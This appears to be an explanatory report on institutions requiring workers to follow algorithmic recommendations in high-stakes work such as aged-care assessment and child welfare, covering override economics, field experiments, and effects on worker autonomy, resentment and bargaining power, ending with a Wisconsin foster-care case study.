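# Mandated compliance with algorithmic recommendations in high-stakes work: effects on worker autonomy, resentment and power

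## What mandated compliance is and how strict it can be

Mandated compliance is an institution's requirement that workers follow an algorithm's recommendations even when they disagree with them. Institutions can enforce it through software, written rules, performance targets or the threat of discipline. Governments and employers have introduced looser and stricter versions in child welfare, policing, the courts, health insurance, aged care and hospitals, where a decision can affect someone's liberty, safety or care.

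Australia's system of home care for older people has one of the strictest mandates. An assessor interviews an older person, for up to three hours if the person's needs are complex, and enters the answers into a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm converts the entries into a funding level. If the result is level 3 and the assessor, who has just watched the person struggle to stand, thinks level 4 is right, the assessor has to accept level 3. Guidance in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers released under freedom-of-information law, forbids using the software's override button to make this change. Officials confirmed the ban to a Senate inquiry, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for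 Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian government agencies, called for a law that would let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate.

### Recommendations, overrides and high stakes

An algorithm, in this setting, is any fixed procedure that turns recorded facts about a person, place or case into an output. Some are machine-learning models, which find patterns in past data. Many are much simpler, such as a form that gives points for each answer, which a clerk could add up by hand. The Australian health department describes its aged-care tool as a rules-based classification algorithm, not a machine-learning model, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. The type of algorithm affects how a tool makes errors and how easily anyone can check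 it, but it has little effect on how strictly workers must follow the tool, since an employer can make either type compulsory just as easily.

The output is often a risk score, a number or category that expresses how likely some outcome is. A score becomes a recommendation only when somebody attaches an action to it, for example a policy that any score above 15 out of 20 leads to a home visit. So people make at least two choices before the worker sees a case: how to calculate the score and where to put the cut-off.

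An override is a worker's decision to depart from the recommendation in a particular case. The worker may choose more or less care than the algorithm recommends, or a harsher or milder response, and an institution may make overrides in one direction easier than in the other.

Work is high-stakes when a decision can harm a person in ways that are hard to undo. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) gives examples that include removing a child from the parents, setting the length of a prison sentence and deciding who qualifies for benefits. It identifies two difficulties with using algorithms for such decisions. Agencies define a good outcome poorly and inconsistently, partly because a person's situation can stabilize and deteriorate several times. The predictions about individuals also rest on aggregate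 administrative records, which are often badly collected and biased. The problem for a mandate is that when worker and algorithm disagree, later events may never show which was right. For example, nobody learns what would have happened at home to a child whom the agency removed. Decisions outside government can have similar stakes, such as when a private insurer stops paying for a nursing-home stay.

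### Degrees of strictness

Institutions can ask for more or less deference to the same algorithm. In rough order of strictness, with a simplified example of each, the main arrangements are:

1. Advice only: a judge finds a risk score in the file and may ignore it without comment.
2. A default that needs a written reason to depart from: a nurse who decides against following an alert has to type in why.
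3. A supervisor's approval: a child-abuse call screener who wants to close a case that the algorithm marks for investigation has to get a manager to sign.
4. A numerical target for agreement: a care coordinator may depart from the prediction for any one patient, but has to stay close to it across the whole caseload.
5. No override at all: an aged-care assessor has to accept the funding level that the software returns.

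An algorithm's recommendation is not a mandate if it is only advice. Requirements for written reasons or a supervisor's approval are soft mandates, as are numerical targets, because workers can still override the recommendation but face some disadvantage for doing so. A hard mandate bans overrides and gives workers no means of making them.

Targets differ from the other soft mandates because they limit the total number of overrides across many cases. A worker who handles *n* cases and must agree with the algorithm in a share *t* of them can override it in at most (1 − *t*) × *n* cases. With 200 cases and a target of 95 percent, the limit is ten. Once the worker has made ten overrides, the next person with unusual circumstances gets the algorithm's answer, however good the argument for an exception, unless the worker is prepared to miss the target. A worker whose caseload happens to include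 more unusual people reaches the limit sooner. A plain agreement target also counts correct overrides the same as mistaken ones.

The order is only a guide to how much pressure workers feel. A supervisor who signs every override request within a minute constrains staff less than a requirement to give written reasons that managers read before each annual appraisal.

The strictness of a mandate can also vary within one tool. Australian assessors may use the override button to recommend residential care, or a short-term programme such as end-of-life care, if they give a reason. The mandate is soft for these choices but hard for the level of ongoing home support. The older person has 28 days from receiving notice to ask the department to reconsider that level, but this gives the assessor no discretion.

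### When advice binds in practice

Written policy is an unreliable guide to how strict a tool is in practice. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that having a person review an automated outcome, known as a human in the loop, does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement. The committee wanted reviewers to have enough information and independence to reach their own view. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) adds a condition from engineering, which is that the reviewer also needs "genuine permission and practical power" to act on that view in the time available. A worker with twenty cases to close by five o'clock may be formally allowed to override the tool but lack the fifteen minutes needed to do so.

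Recording each override under the worker's name adds to the pressure to comply, because a worker who overrides the score and turns out wrong has to defend the choice alone, while one who followed it can point to the score. Review by a manager makes overriding riskier for the worker, and the prospect of discipline makes it riskier still. The Australian papers show a mild version of this. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing planned to monitor the override button regularly and, through its contract management, to raise any use outside the guidance with the organisations that employ assessors. It did not threaten punishment, and it promised a "supportive and educational approach" while everyone adjusted. Still, an organisation that depends on a government contract has a reason to keep its override numbers low, and it may pass that pressure on to its staff.

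Software can even remove judgement that the law requires. Australia's Parliament changed the law so that officials had to consider job seekers' individual circumstances before cancelling their payments. The responsible agencies did not update their automated system to match, and Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, found their actions "contrary to law", according to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*. The employment department almost certainly knew about the change, since the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* notes that the department had developed the legislation.

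A high rate of agreement is weak evidence that workers have to follow a tool's recommendations, since they may simply think the algorithm is right. Cases in which the worker recorded a judgement before seeing the recommendation are much more informative, as are changes in the rules. If overrides drop sharply when managers begin reviewing them, and the mix of cases has stayed the same, the review is the most likely explanation.

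### Why frontline workers have discretion

A mandate restricts discretion, the room a worker has to choose among courses of action using their own judgement. The standard account of discretion at the front line comes from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. He first presented the idea at a political science conference in *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969), and followed it with a book, *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). The book applies the term "street-level bureaucracy" to schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and other agencies whose workers deal with the public and have wide discretion over benefits and sanctions, so teachers, patrol officers and social workers are all street-level bureaucrats. Research on the idea has "burgeoned" since the book came out, according to *Street-Level bureaucracy in public administration* (Chang and Brewer, 2022),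 a systematic review of the field.

Discretion exists at this level for practical reasons. No legislature can write a rule for every family or every street corner. Much of what matters comes up in conversation or is visible only to someone on the scene, and supervisors are seldom there. Rules also conflict, and budgets rarely cover everyone who qualifies, so somebody has to choose. A worker with discretion can fit the decision to the person, notice a fact the form has no box for, and catch an obvious mistake before it does harm.

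Saxena and colleagues divide discretion into professional expertise, value judgements and heuristic decision-making (the use of rules of thumb). These categories help describe what a mandate takes away. An assessor who must accept a funding level still needs expertise to conduct the interview, but can no longer make the value judgement about whether a person's hardship deserves more than the usual amount.

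One argument for restricting overrides is that assessors' freedom to override leads to inconsistent decisions. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the Australian health department, told the Senate inquiry that under the old system people with similar clinical needs got vastly different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. The Medical Republic reported him as saying that assessors approved roughly 20 to 25 percent of home-care packages at the highest level in 2024–25, but as many as 60 percent in some jurisdictions. These figures don't prove inconsistency on their own, because some areas may have sicker residents than others, but differences in health alone are unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

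Workers can also show favouritism, doing more for clients who are likeable or persistent, or whose children know how to write a complaint. When money is short, that leaves less for quieter clients. The democratic argument is that if an elected government has decided how much care the public will fund, an assessor who rounds up a client's needs out of kindness is spending money on a basis that voters never approved.

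Lipsky argued that workers' social backgrounds and experiences do not yield a persuasive theory of bias in these agencies. He cited the sociologist Eliot Freidson, who concluded that the organisation of the immediate work environment explains some parts of professional performance far better than socialisation does. On this view, caseworkers with too many cases sort people into quick categories because they have to work fast, and a new recruit with better attitudes will soon do much the same. This strengthens the argument for an algorithm that applies the same weights to everybody. But the same hurried caseworker usually fills in the form the algorithm uses, so the quick categories can enter the calculation as data, which limits what the algorithm can achieve.

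### Autonomy, resentment and power

Autonomy is a worker's control over their own decisions. Evidence that workers have lost it includes the text of the rules, the options on the screen, and the number of cases in which workers followed the algorithm despite disagreeing with it. Control over the inputs is a weaker kind of control. When a member of parliament complained that experienced clinicians could not override the Australian tool, the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, replied that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" and relies on assessors documenting their advice first, as quoted in HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026). His reply describes the inputs fairly but doesn't address the complaint about the result. Workers who control only the inputs may game them by entering data so that the algorithm returns the result they want, which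 recovers some autonomy but makes the records false.

Resentment is anger at a constraint that the worker feels is unfair. It can show in interviews, complaints, resistance or resignations, all of which need careful interpretation. A worker may think a tool is inaccurate without feeling wronged by it, or may manipulate the inputs out of concern for a client rather than anger. Resignations seem to be stronger evidence because the worker gives up a job, but the reason for leaving matters. HelloCare (2026) reported that one Australian assessor resigned in protest, and that assessors compared the process to "Russian roulette" because they could not adjust scores even when they believed that someone needed more care. That counts as resentment of the mandate. Two other former assessors told The Weekly SOURCE (2026) that corner-cutting, inadequate training and unrealistic workloads had forced them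 out. Their departures are better evidence of problems with the job as a whole than of resentment of the ban on overrides. Press reports also over-represent unhappy workers, since those who are content with the software have little reason to contact a journalist.

Power is the ability to influence decisions, pay and conditions. It includes a worker's bargaining position, which is what the worker can obtain from an employer given what each side would lose if the worker left or refused. The best evidence about power is concrete, such as a change in wages, staffing or the qualifications an employer asks for, or a successful campaign to alter the tool. Testimony is weaker evidence. The two former assessors also said that the new system was downgrading their clinical skills, which would matter for power if employers then hired cheaper staff, but two anonymous accounts cannot establish that. A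 mandate does not necessarily weaken workers. If the algorithm is useless without careful observations that only trained staff can make, those staff can still put pressure on their employer by threatening to walk out. A job title is not enough to show who has power, because one person can have formal authority (the right to decide) while another has real authority (effective control over what is decided).

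Autonomy, resentment and power can change independently. A caseworker who loses control over a decision may be relieved if either choice would have brought blame. A nurse may keep the final say but resent having to justify it in writing every day. A union might win a say in a tool's design while its members still follow its results without exception. Workers can also be content with software that makes them easier to replace. None of the three shows whether decisions improved, because a tool that infuriates staff may still direct care to the people who need it most.

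## What economics and psychology predict when overrides are restricted

Employers have several reasons to restrict overrides. Consistency, which Australian officials invoked for aged care, is the easiest to defend in public. Restrictions also help control costs. An agency can predict its spending fairly well if it can estimate how many people will score at each level and knows that no worker can move anyone to a higher one.

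Some employers fear that overrides let prejudice or favouritism back into decisions. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) cites research on cash transfers and anti-corruption monitoring in which limiting officials' discretion helped by curbing favouritism and similar abuses. Other employers may want a defence against discrimination claims. They can show that they applied one rule to everybody, whereas each override gives the claimant's lawyer another decision to compare. This protection is limited because a biased rule repeats its bias in every case. A rule without exceptions may also be unlawful where the law requires officials to consider individual circumstances, which was the problem with Australia's automated cancellation of job seekers' payments.

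An employer could want all of this even if the algorithm is no more accurate than its staff. Consistent decisions can still be wrong, and a predictable budget can leave out people who need help. Whether a ban on overrides improves decisions depends on the quality of the overrides it would prevent.

### When overrides improve decisions

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to investigate a report of child abuse. Let *q* be the share of overrides that are correct, meaning that the worker's choice is better than the recommendation. Allowing overrides pays when

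*q* × (loss from following a wrong recommendation) > (1 − *q*) × (loss from overriding a right one).

Suppose an agency handles 1,000 cases and its workers override the algorithm in 100 of them. A ban on overrides would not change the other 900, where worker and algorithm agree. If 60 of the overrides are correct, allowing them prevents 60 mistakes and causes 40, so the agency makes 20 fewer mistakes than it would under a ban. If only 40 are correct, it makes 20 more. Using these totals to compare the two policies assumes that the workers' mistakes and the algorithm's mistakes do equal harm.

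The two kinds of mistake seldom do equal harm in high-stakes work. Suppose that wrongly closing a case does three times as much harm as wrongly opening one, and that all 100 overrides open cases the algorithm would have closed. The 40 correct overrides prevent 40 × 3 = 120 units of harm and the 60 mistaken ones cause 60 × 1 = 60, so the overrides are worth allowing even though most are wrong. The break-even value of *q*, the share of overrides that are correct, is the harm from overriding a right recommendation divided by the sum of the two harms. This is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25 percent, for overrides that open cases, and 75 percent for overrides that close them. An agency can therefore have good reason to make overrides easier in one direction than in the other.

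An algorithm's overall accuracy isn't enough to determine whether banning overrides would improve decisions. In the first example, if the algorithm were wrong in those 60 cases and in ten others, it would be right 93 percent of the time, but a ban would still make the agency's decisions worse.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. If a private insurer wrongly stops paying for a nursing-home stay, the patient may lose weeks of care, while the insurer may only have to pay for handling an appeal. An insurer that weighs only its own losses will see little value in overrides that extend care, even when they are correct.

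The value of *q* can also change with the rules. Suppose the agency starts to require written reasons, and overrides fall from 100 to 50. If workers mostly give up their weaker overrides, so that 40 of the remaining 50 are correct, the net gain rises from 20 avoided mistakes to 30. If they give up good and bad overrides at the same rate, *q* stays at 60 percent, so 30 of the 50 are correct and the gain falls to 10. A soft mandate can therefore do better than either a ban or complete freedom, but only if the extra effort deters bad overrides more than good ones.

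Most agencies would struggle to measure *q* because they see only the result of the choice they made. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) modeled this problem mathematically. In their model, people who make high-stakes decisions can remain uncertain indefinitely about whether a machine is better than they are, according to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*. The quality of overrides also varies between people who do the same job, as *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found among bail judges, so a few workers' overrides can be well worth keeping even when the average is poor.

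### Field experiments on discretion

*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) provides some of the best evidence for restricting overrides. It evaluates an eight-week pilot in 2016 with restaurant inspectors in a large American city. Inspectors first ranked the restaurants in their area in the order they planned to visit them. The city then added the top choices of two algorithms. One averaged each restaurant's past violations. The other was a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and also used data from the review site Yelp. The city shuffled all the names into one list and asked inspectors to work down it, without telling them that algorithms had produced some of the entries.

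Inspectors reached only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on the lists, and they were half as likely to visit an algorithm's choices as their own. Yet the algorithms' choices had higher violation scores. The city scored a minor violation as 1 point, a critical one as 2 and a risk of food-borne illness as 5. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points, and those that either algorithm had picked averaged about 5 points more. The simple-average algorithm did almost as well as the random forest, though the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference. Glaeser and colleagues found little sign that the inspectors' choices had other benefits, such as less travel, more overdue visits or more serious violations.

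These results suggest that free overrides can waste much of an algorithm's potential benefit, but the evidence has weaknesses. A restaurant with many past violations may simply have had a strict inspector. The comparison also covers only the third of restaurants that inspectors visited, although the researchers found little evidence that this could explain the whole gap. Most importantly, the city never enforced the list, so nobody knows whether inspectors would have searched as carefully on visits they thought were pointless. The later journal version of *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* reports interviews with 55 inspection departments in other cities, all of which also gave inspectors considerable authority over their decisions.

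Peru's environmental enforcement agency tried something closer to a hard mandate in 2023. Its managers had always chosen which legal analyst would handle each case. Ferreira and Cermeño León randomly split 95 analysts, who had 1,405 cases between them, into two groups. Managers continued to choose cases for 39 analysts, while the other 56 received lists from an optimisation program designed to maximise the number of cases completed within each analyst's capacity. The program removed the managers' discretion over those assignments, but the analysts still used their own judgement on each case.

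The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases that analysts finished on time by about 5 percentage points, from 40 percent. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.07); if the lists had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100. Fines and appeals showed no detectable difference, so the slower analysts do not seem to have been more careful. The researchers attribute the delays to the algorithm not giving complex cases to experienced analysts, as managers did. It had little chance of doing so because the agency ran it before hiring about a third of the analysts who would receive the lists. The managers also had fewer analysts than usual to match with cases, which made their task easier and may have improved their results. The agency also tested showing analysts suggested completion dates that they could ignore. This raised on-time completion by about 4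 points, mainly in cases that managers had assigned.

Studies in business are similarly divided. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues (2025) at an American chain of car-parts shops. Letting staff adjust the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92 percent on average, with the greatest benefit for products with high margins or little sales history. An earlier experiment at a car-parts retailer, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), let merchants override an algorithm's decisions, and the same overview cites it as an example of overrides harming performance. Garcia and colleagues (2025) found that hotel managers knew useful things that a pricing algorithm didn't, but changed prices too seldom to benefit from them. The hotels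 would have done better by leaving prices entirely to the algorithm.

Workers' private knowledge seems to help only when they can tell that it matters. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that people tend to blend their own prediction with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they know something it lacks. Telling them which facts the algorithm uses reduced this error. An employer worried about bad overrides could therefore try giving staff that information before banning overrides, since it might raise *q* while keeping the good overrides. However, these studies are a weak guide to decisions about someone's liberty or safety, because a hotel can correct a bad price the next morning.

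### Authority and the effort to find things out

The override rule treats the worker's knowledge as fixed, but a mandate may change how much the worker tries to learn. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the standard economic account of this. In its model, an employer and a worker must choose one of several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. Both can investigate, which takes effort. The employer learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the worker with probability *e*. They may prefer different projects.

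If the employer has formal authority, an informed employer picks the project that suits the employer best. An uninformed employer accepts whatever an informed worker proposes, because a blind choice could be worse. In that situation the worker has real authority without the formal kind. The worker's effort therefore pays off only when the employer has failed to learn anything, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. If *b* is what the worker gains from their preferred project, they will go on investigating until the cost of a little more effort equals

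(1 − *E*) × *b*.

The worker finds out less when the employer overrules them more often. If the employer hands over formal authority, an informed worker can always choose the project they prefer. The return to effort becomes (1 − *kE*) × *b*, where *k*, which is at most 1, is the fraction of *b* that the worker could expect if the employer chose. Whenever *k* is below 1, this return is larger than when the employer keeps authority, so the worker investigates more. But the employer loses control and must sometimes accept a project that suits the worker better.

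In an illustrative example, *b* is 10 and the cost of a little more effort is 20 × *e*. If the employer is informed 60 percent of the time and keeps authority, the worker's return is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so *e* is 0.2. If the worker has authority, *k* is 0.5 and the employer is still informed 60 percent of the time, the return is 0.7 × 10 = 7 and *e* rises to 0.35.

A hard mandate is roughly the case in which *E* equals 1. The algorithm always produces an answer and the employer always accepts it, so the return to the worker's own investigation is zero. Suppose an aged-care assessor knows that her notes cannot change the result. She notices that a widower has stopped using his upstairs bathroom, and could spend twenty minutes finding out why. The reason may still affect his score if the form has a question about bathing, but anything she learns that fits none of the questions can't affect his funding,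 and she has another visit to get to. Many assessors would ask anyway, out of professional duty or because a good note might help the man request a review, and the model leaves out such motives. It still gives a reason to expect thinner notes over time, which would make the algorithm's mistakes harder to find.

The model also predicts that workers will withhold some information from their employer. Information from a worker makes it easier for the employer to investigate, which makes the employer more likely to overrule the worker. When their aims differ enough, the worker does better by staying quiet. A caseworker who has discovered that a certain answer raises a client's score therefore has a reason not to tell the people who maintain the tool. *Strategic automation and decision making authority*, a more recent theoretical paper, similarly concludes that firms with more access to automation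 centralise more decisions, and that strategic automation makes communication inside the firm less informative.

The same theory also offers an argument for mandates. Aghion and Tirole conclude that an employer who is already very well informed should keep authority, since a worker's extra effort would add little. A highly accurate algorithm may put an employer in that position. They also describe a middle arrangement in which the worker acts without approval and the employer can reverse the decision later at some cost. The employer then steps in only when a lot is at stake, and the worker keeps some incentive to investigate. Managers who review only the most expensive overrides do something similar. Requiring approval for every override may achieve less than it seems to, because overloaded managers tend to approve proposals without examining them.

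Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) apply this trade-off to AI in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They conclude that an employer who needs workers to keep making an effort is more likely to leave the decision with them, and may invest less in making the AI reliable, because workers have less reason to think for themselves when they can rely on an excellent system.

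Workers can put in less effort even without a mandate. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when an AI gave them a confident prediction. They also gave the predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident about their own information. So an employer comparing a mandate with free overrides should not assume that workers with the final say will study every case closely.

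*Early autonomy over AI boosts employee motivation* (University of Auckland, 2024) describes an experiment in which Frank Ma, Stijn Masschelein and Vincent Chong varied when people could overrule an AI. The 161 participants did online tasks that simulated work with a decision system. Some could overrule the system from the start and others only later. The delay reduced motivation, and people who had both early control and performance pay learned the task faster. This fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction. However, the university's summary gives no effect sizes, and a delay is milder than a permanent ban.

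### Pay and bargaining position

Economists often represent a worker's bargaining position with a formula in which the two sides divide whatever they gain by staying together:

pay = outside option + *β* × (worker's value − outside option − employer's payoff with a replacement).

The outside option is what the worker could get elsewhere. The employer's payoff with a replacement is what the employer would have left after hiring, training and paying somebody else. The worker's share of the gain, *β*, lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for workers who bargain harder. In a hypothetical case, a nurse is worth 100 to a hospital and could get 40 elsewhere, and the hospital's payoff with a replacement would be 20. If the nurse stays, the two sides together gain 100 − 40 − 20 = 40. If *β* is 0.5, the nurse gets half of that gain on top of the outside option, for a pay of 40 + 20 = 60.

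Now suppose the hospital requires nurses to follow an algorithm. A newcomer needs less experience to do the job acceptably, so the hospital's payoff with a replacement rises to 40. The gain from staying together shrinks to 20, and the nurse's pay falls to 50. Pay falls because the hospital has less to lose if the nurse leaves, even though the nurse is worth as much as before.

Other effects of the mandate can soften the loss or deepen it, as this table of invented figures shows.

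| Situation | Worker's value | Outside option | Payoff with replacement | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mandate | 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Replacements become easier to use | 100 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| The worker also needs 6 more to put up with the job | 100 | 46 | 40 | 53 |
| Replacements become easier to use, and the worker finds out less | 90 | 40 | 40 | 45 |

The third row reflects an old idea in economics, that employers have to pay extra for unpleasant work. Aghion and Tirole similarly note that an employer can pay workers less if it lets them decide something they care about. Taking that decision away should then cost the employer something, provided that workers have other jobs to go to. If they don't, they may have to accept the change.

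Resignations can also strengthen the position of those who stay. When experienced staff leave faster than the employer can train new people, replacements become harder to find and less useful. A licence can have the same effect. If the law says that only a registered nurse may do the work, the hospital can't hire school-leavers even if they could follow the algorithm, and in the example the payoff with a replacement may stay near 20. Skilled staff are also harder to replace when the algorithm depends on observations that only they can make. Workers who bargain together are in a stronger position still, because replacing a whole department at once is much harder than replacing one person.

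Which of these forces is stronger may depend on what kind of work is left for people. In *Expertise*, a study of automation in general, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that most jobs combine tasks that need a lot of expertise with tasks that need little. If automation takes over the expert tasks, less qualified people can do what remains, so more of them enter the occupation and wages fall. If it takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and wages rise. They found that wages rose and employment fell in occupations that lost simple tasks to automation, while the reverse happened in those that lost expert tasks.

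Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, illustrate the difference with accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Computers took over routine work from both, but with opposite effects on their pay and numbers. Accounting clerks were left with the harder problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost the part of their job that had needed more skill.

The theory's prediction for a mandate depends on which part of the job the algorithm replaces. If the rule leaves a caseworker only to type in answers and read out the result, it removes an expert task, and the theory predicts lower pay and easier entry. If the software fills in the forms and the caseworker spends the time saved on difficult interviews, the theory predicts higher pay and harder entry, even if the caseworker has to accept the final score. A job could therefore require more expertise even though the worker has less autonomy.

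This remains an inference. Autor and Thompson measured automation across whole occupations and did not study requirements to obey an algorithm. The studies of restaurant inspectors and Peruvian analysts measured violations and completed cases but did not compare pay. A direct test would track wages for the same job in agencies that introduced a mandate and in similar ones that didn't. Many public employers set pay by grade, so the effect might not appear in wages for several years. It might appear sooner in job advertisements, if an agency that used to ask for a nursing degree began to accept a short course.

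### Control and resentment

People may dislike a mandate even if it doesn't reduce their pay. Psychologists use the term reactance for the urge to restore a freedom that someone has threatened or removed. It can lead people to resist an instruction, do what it forbids, or criticise whoever gave it. At work this might mean arguing with a supervisor, working around the software or manipulating the inputs.

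A small amount of control may prevent some of this. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which people earned money for accurate forecasts and could use either their own forecasts or those of an imperfect algorithm built by experts. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This held even when the experimenters severely restricted the size or number of changes.

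This gives employers a reason to allow narrow overrides instead of banning them completely. An agency might let assessors move a person up or down by one funding level, which would limit the harm from a bad override and might make staff more willing to accept the tool. Such small adjustments aren't possible when the decision is yes or no. But if people are content with trivial control, an employer can win their acceptance with a right that hardly ever changes a decision. The participants were also free to reject the algorithm altogether, so the studies are better evidence of people's willingness to use one than of how they feel when they have no choice.

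Some of the resistance may have little to do with algorithms, because people seem to value making decisions themselves. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two paid laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which people chose whether to hand decisions to an AI or to another person. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, and were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. If people do value making the decision themselves, evidence of a tool's accuracy will not remove all the resentment that a mandate causes, and a rule requiring workers to obey a senior colleague might annoy them just as much.

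Experiments on algorithmic management give conflicting results. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) cites work suggesting that AI management reduces motivation, including Schlund and Zitek (2024), who compared monitoring by algorithms with monitoring by people. One possible reason is that people expect a human observer to understand context and make allowances. Other studies found higher productivity under algorithms, especially among workers who expected human managers to be biased.

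Dong and colleagues ran their own experiment in the video game Minecraft. They gave 382 players three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned the player 0, 20 or 50 cents. Players earned an average of 29 cents a round under human managers. They earned 18 cents, about 40 percent less, under an algorithm that used rules about their progress, with no detectable loss of motivation or sense of fairness. They earned only 11 cents under a second algorithm, trained on people's ratings of recorded games, and their motivation and fairness ratings both fell.

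Players' reactions to low ratings seem to explain this. They felt unfairly treated when a human rated them below their own assessment of their skill. This reaction was much weaker when the rule-based algorithm gave the rating, but it returned when a human manager gave the rating after seeing the algorithm's recommendation. By analogy, a caseworker might resent a supervisor who refuses an override more than software that doesn't allow one. That would make a hard mandate easier to bear than a soft one in this respect, even though it removes more autonomy. The analogy is loose because the algorithm judged the players' work but never told them what to do. The players were also mostly young men who could not talk to one another, and the game lasted about forty minutes. A nurse who has seen the same alert go wrong for a year and discussed it with colleagues may be much less forgiving.

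Workers who stay calm may still be treated badly. Dong and colleagues warn that employers can exploit workers more easily when an algorithm seems impartial, because workers feel less of the anger that normally restrains employers. In the bargaining example, a mandate could weaken workers' position without provoking the complaints or resignations that would alert anyone to it.

### Blame without control

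Mandates also affect who takes the blame for a bad decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a common problem in complex automated systems. She argues that the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings, stalled the plane. Much of the public discussion focused more on the pilots' errors than on a system that had given them little practice for this situation.

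Soft mandates seem especially likely to create this situation. A care coordinator who has to agree with an algorithm in 95 percent of cases might follow its recommendation to send a patient home too early. The employer could then truthfully say that the coordinator had the right to override it. If the coordinator had overridden the algorithm more often, the employer could have complained about the missed target. The worker keeps the formal right to decide and takes the blame, while the employer's target strongly influences the decision.

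Workers may still be blamed for decisions they had no power to override, even though a hard mandate ought to make responsibility clearer. The family deals only with the assessor, whose name may also be on the form. An employer can also argue that the worker entered the wrong data, which is sometimes true and is hard to disprove months later. Workers who expect this have a reason to record every detail that could protect them. This extra effort partly offsets the loss of effort in Aghion and Tirole's model, though notes written for self-protection may be of little use to the client.

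## Foster-care caseworkers in Wisconsin and a score required by law

Wisconsin requires child-welfare agencies to rate every foster child's needs with a standard tool, and a formula uses the ratings to set part of the foster parents' pay. Caseworkers enter the ratings but cannot directly change the resulting amount. Saxena and colleagues found in a 2021 study that caseworkers at a Milwaukee agency often raised the ratings when foster parents thought the amount was too low.

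### Eight months at a Milwaukee agency

The agency is a private non-profit under contract to the state, so it must use the tools the state prescribes. It served about 900 families and 1,300 children. The research took place in Milwaukee (Saxena, *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector*, 2023), and the study's acknowledgements name the agency as SaintA. It is now called Wellpoint Care Network, according to the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Wisconsin Child Placing Agencies (CPA)* (2026).

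Devansh Saxena, the lead researcher, sat in on 55 team meetings between August 2019 and March 2020. Fifteen were planning meetings near the start of a case. The other 40 were later consultations about finding the child a permanent home through return to the parents, adoption or guardianship. He then interviewed 20 staff members and could ask them about specific things he had seen in the meetings.

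Only two of those 20 were case managers, the frontline workers who visit families. The researchers concentrated on supervisors and consultants because case managers seldom stayed long. All eight supervisors had once been case managers, but six other interviewees specialised in permanent placements and did not list the mandated pay tool among their daily tools. The counts below therefore partly reflect what senior staff had seen or heard rather than done themselves. The researchers did not interview foster parents or children.

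### A framework for judging tools

Saxena and colleagues built a framework called ADMAPS (Algorithmic Decision-Making Adapted for the Public Sector) to organise their findings. It has three parts, each with three headings.

- **Human discretion** covers professional expertise, value judgements (such as how to weigh a mother's wish to have her son back against his need for a settled home) and heuristics, the rules of thumb that help workers pick out the facts that matter in a particular case.
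- **Bureaucratic processes** cover resources and constraints, administration and training, and laws and policies. A tool may work well on paper but fail because nobody has time to fill it in properly.
- **Algorithmic decision-making** covers the data a tool uses, the type of support it gives (whether it predicts an outcome or helps people choose what to do) and how uncertain its results are.

The researchers judged each tool by counting how many interviewees described a good or bad effect under each of the nine headings. Under resources, for example, eight people said the pay tool was useful for establishing a child's needs and the foster parents' payment, while 14 said it created new constraints. The framework makes it easier to notice when a tool helps one part of the system at the expense of another, such as by giving the state a convenient way to allocate money but leaving workers no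 discretion.

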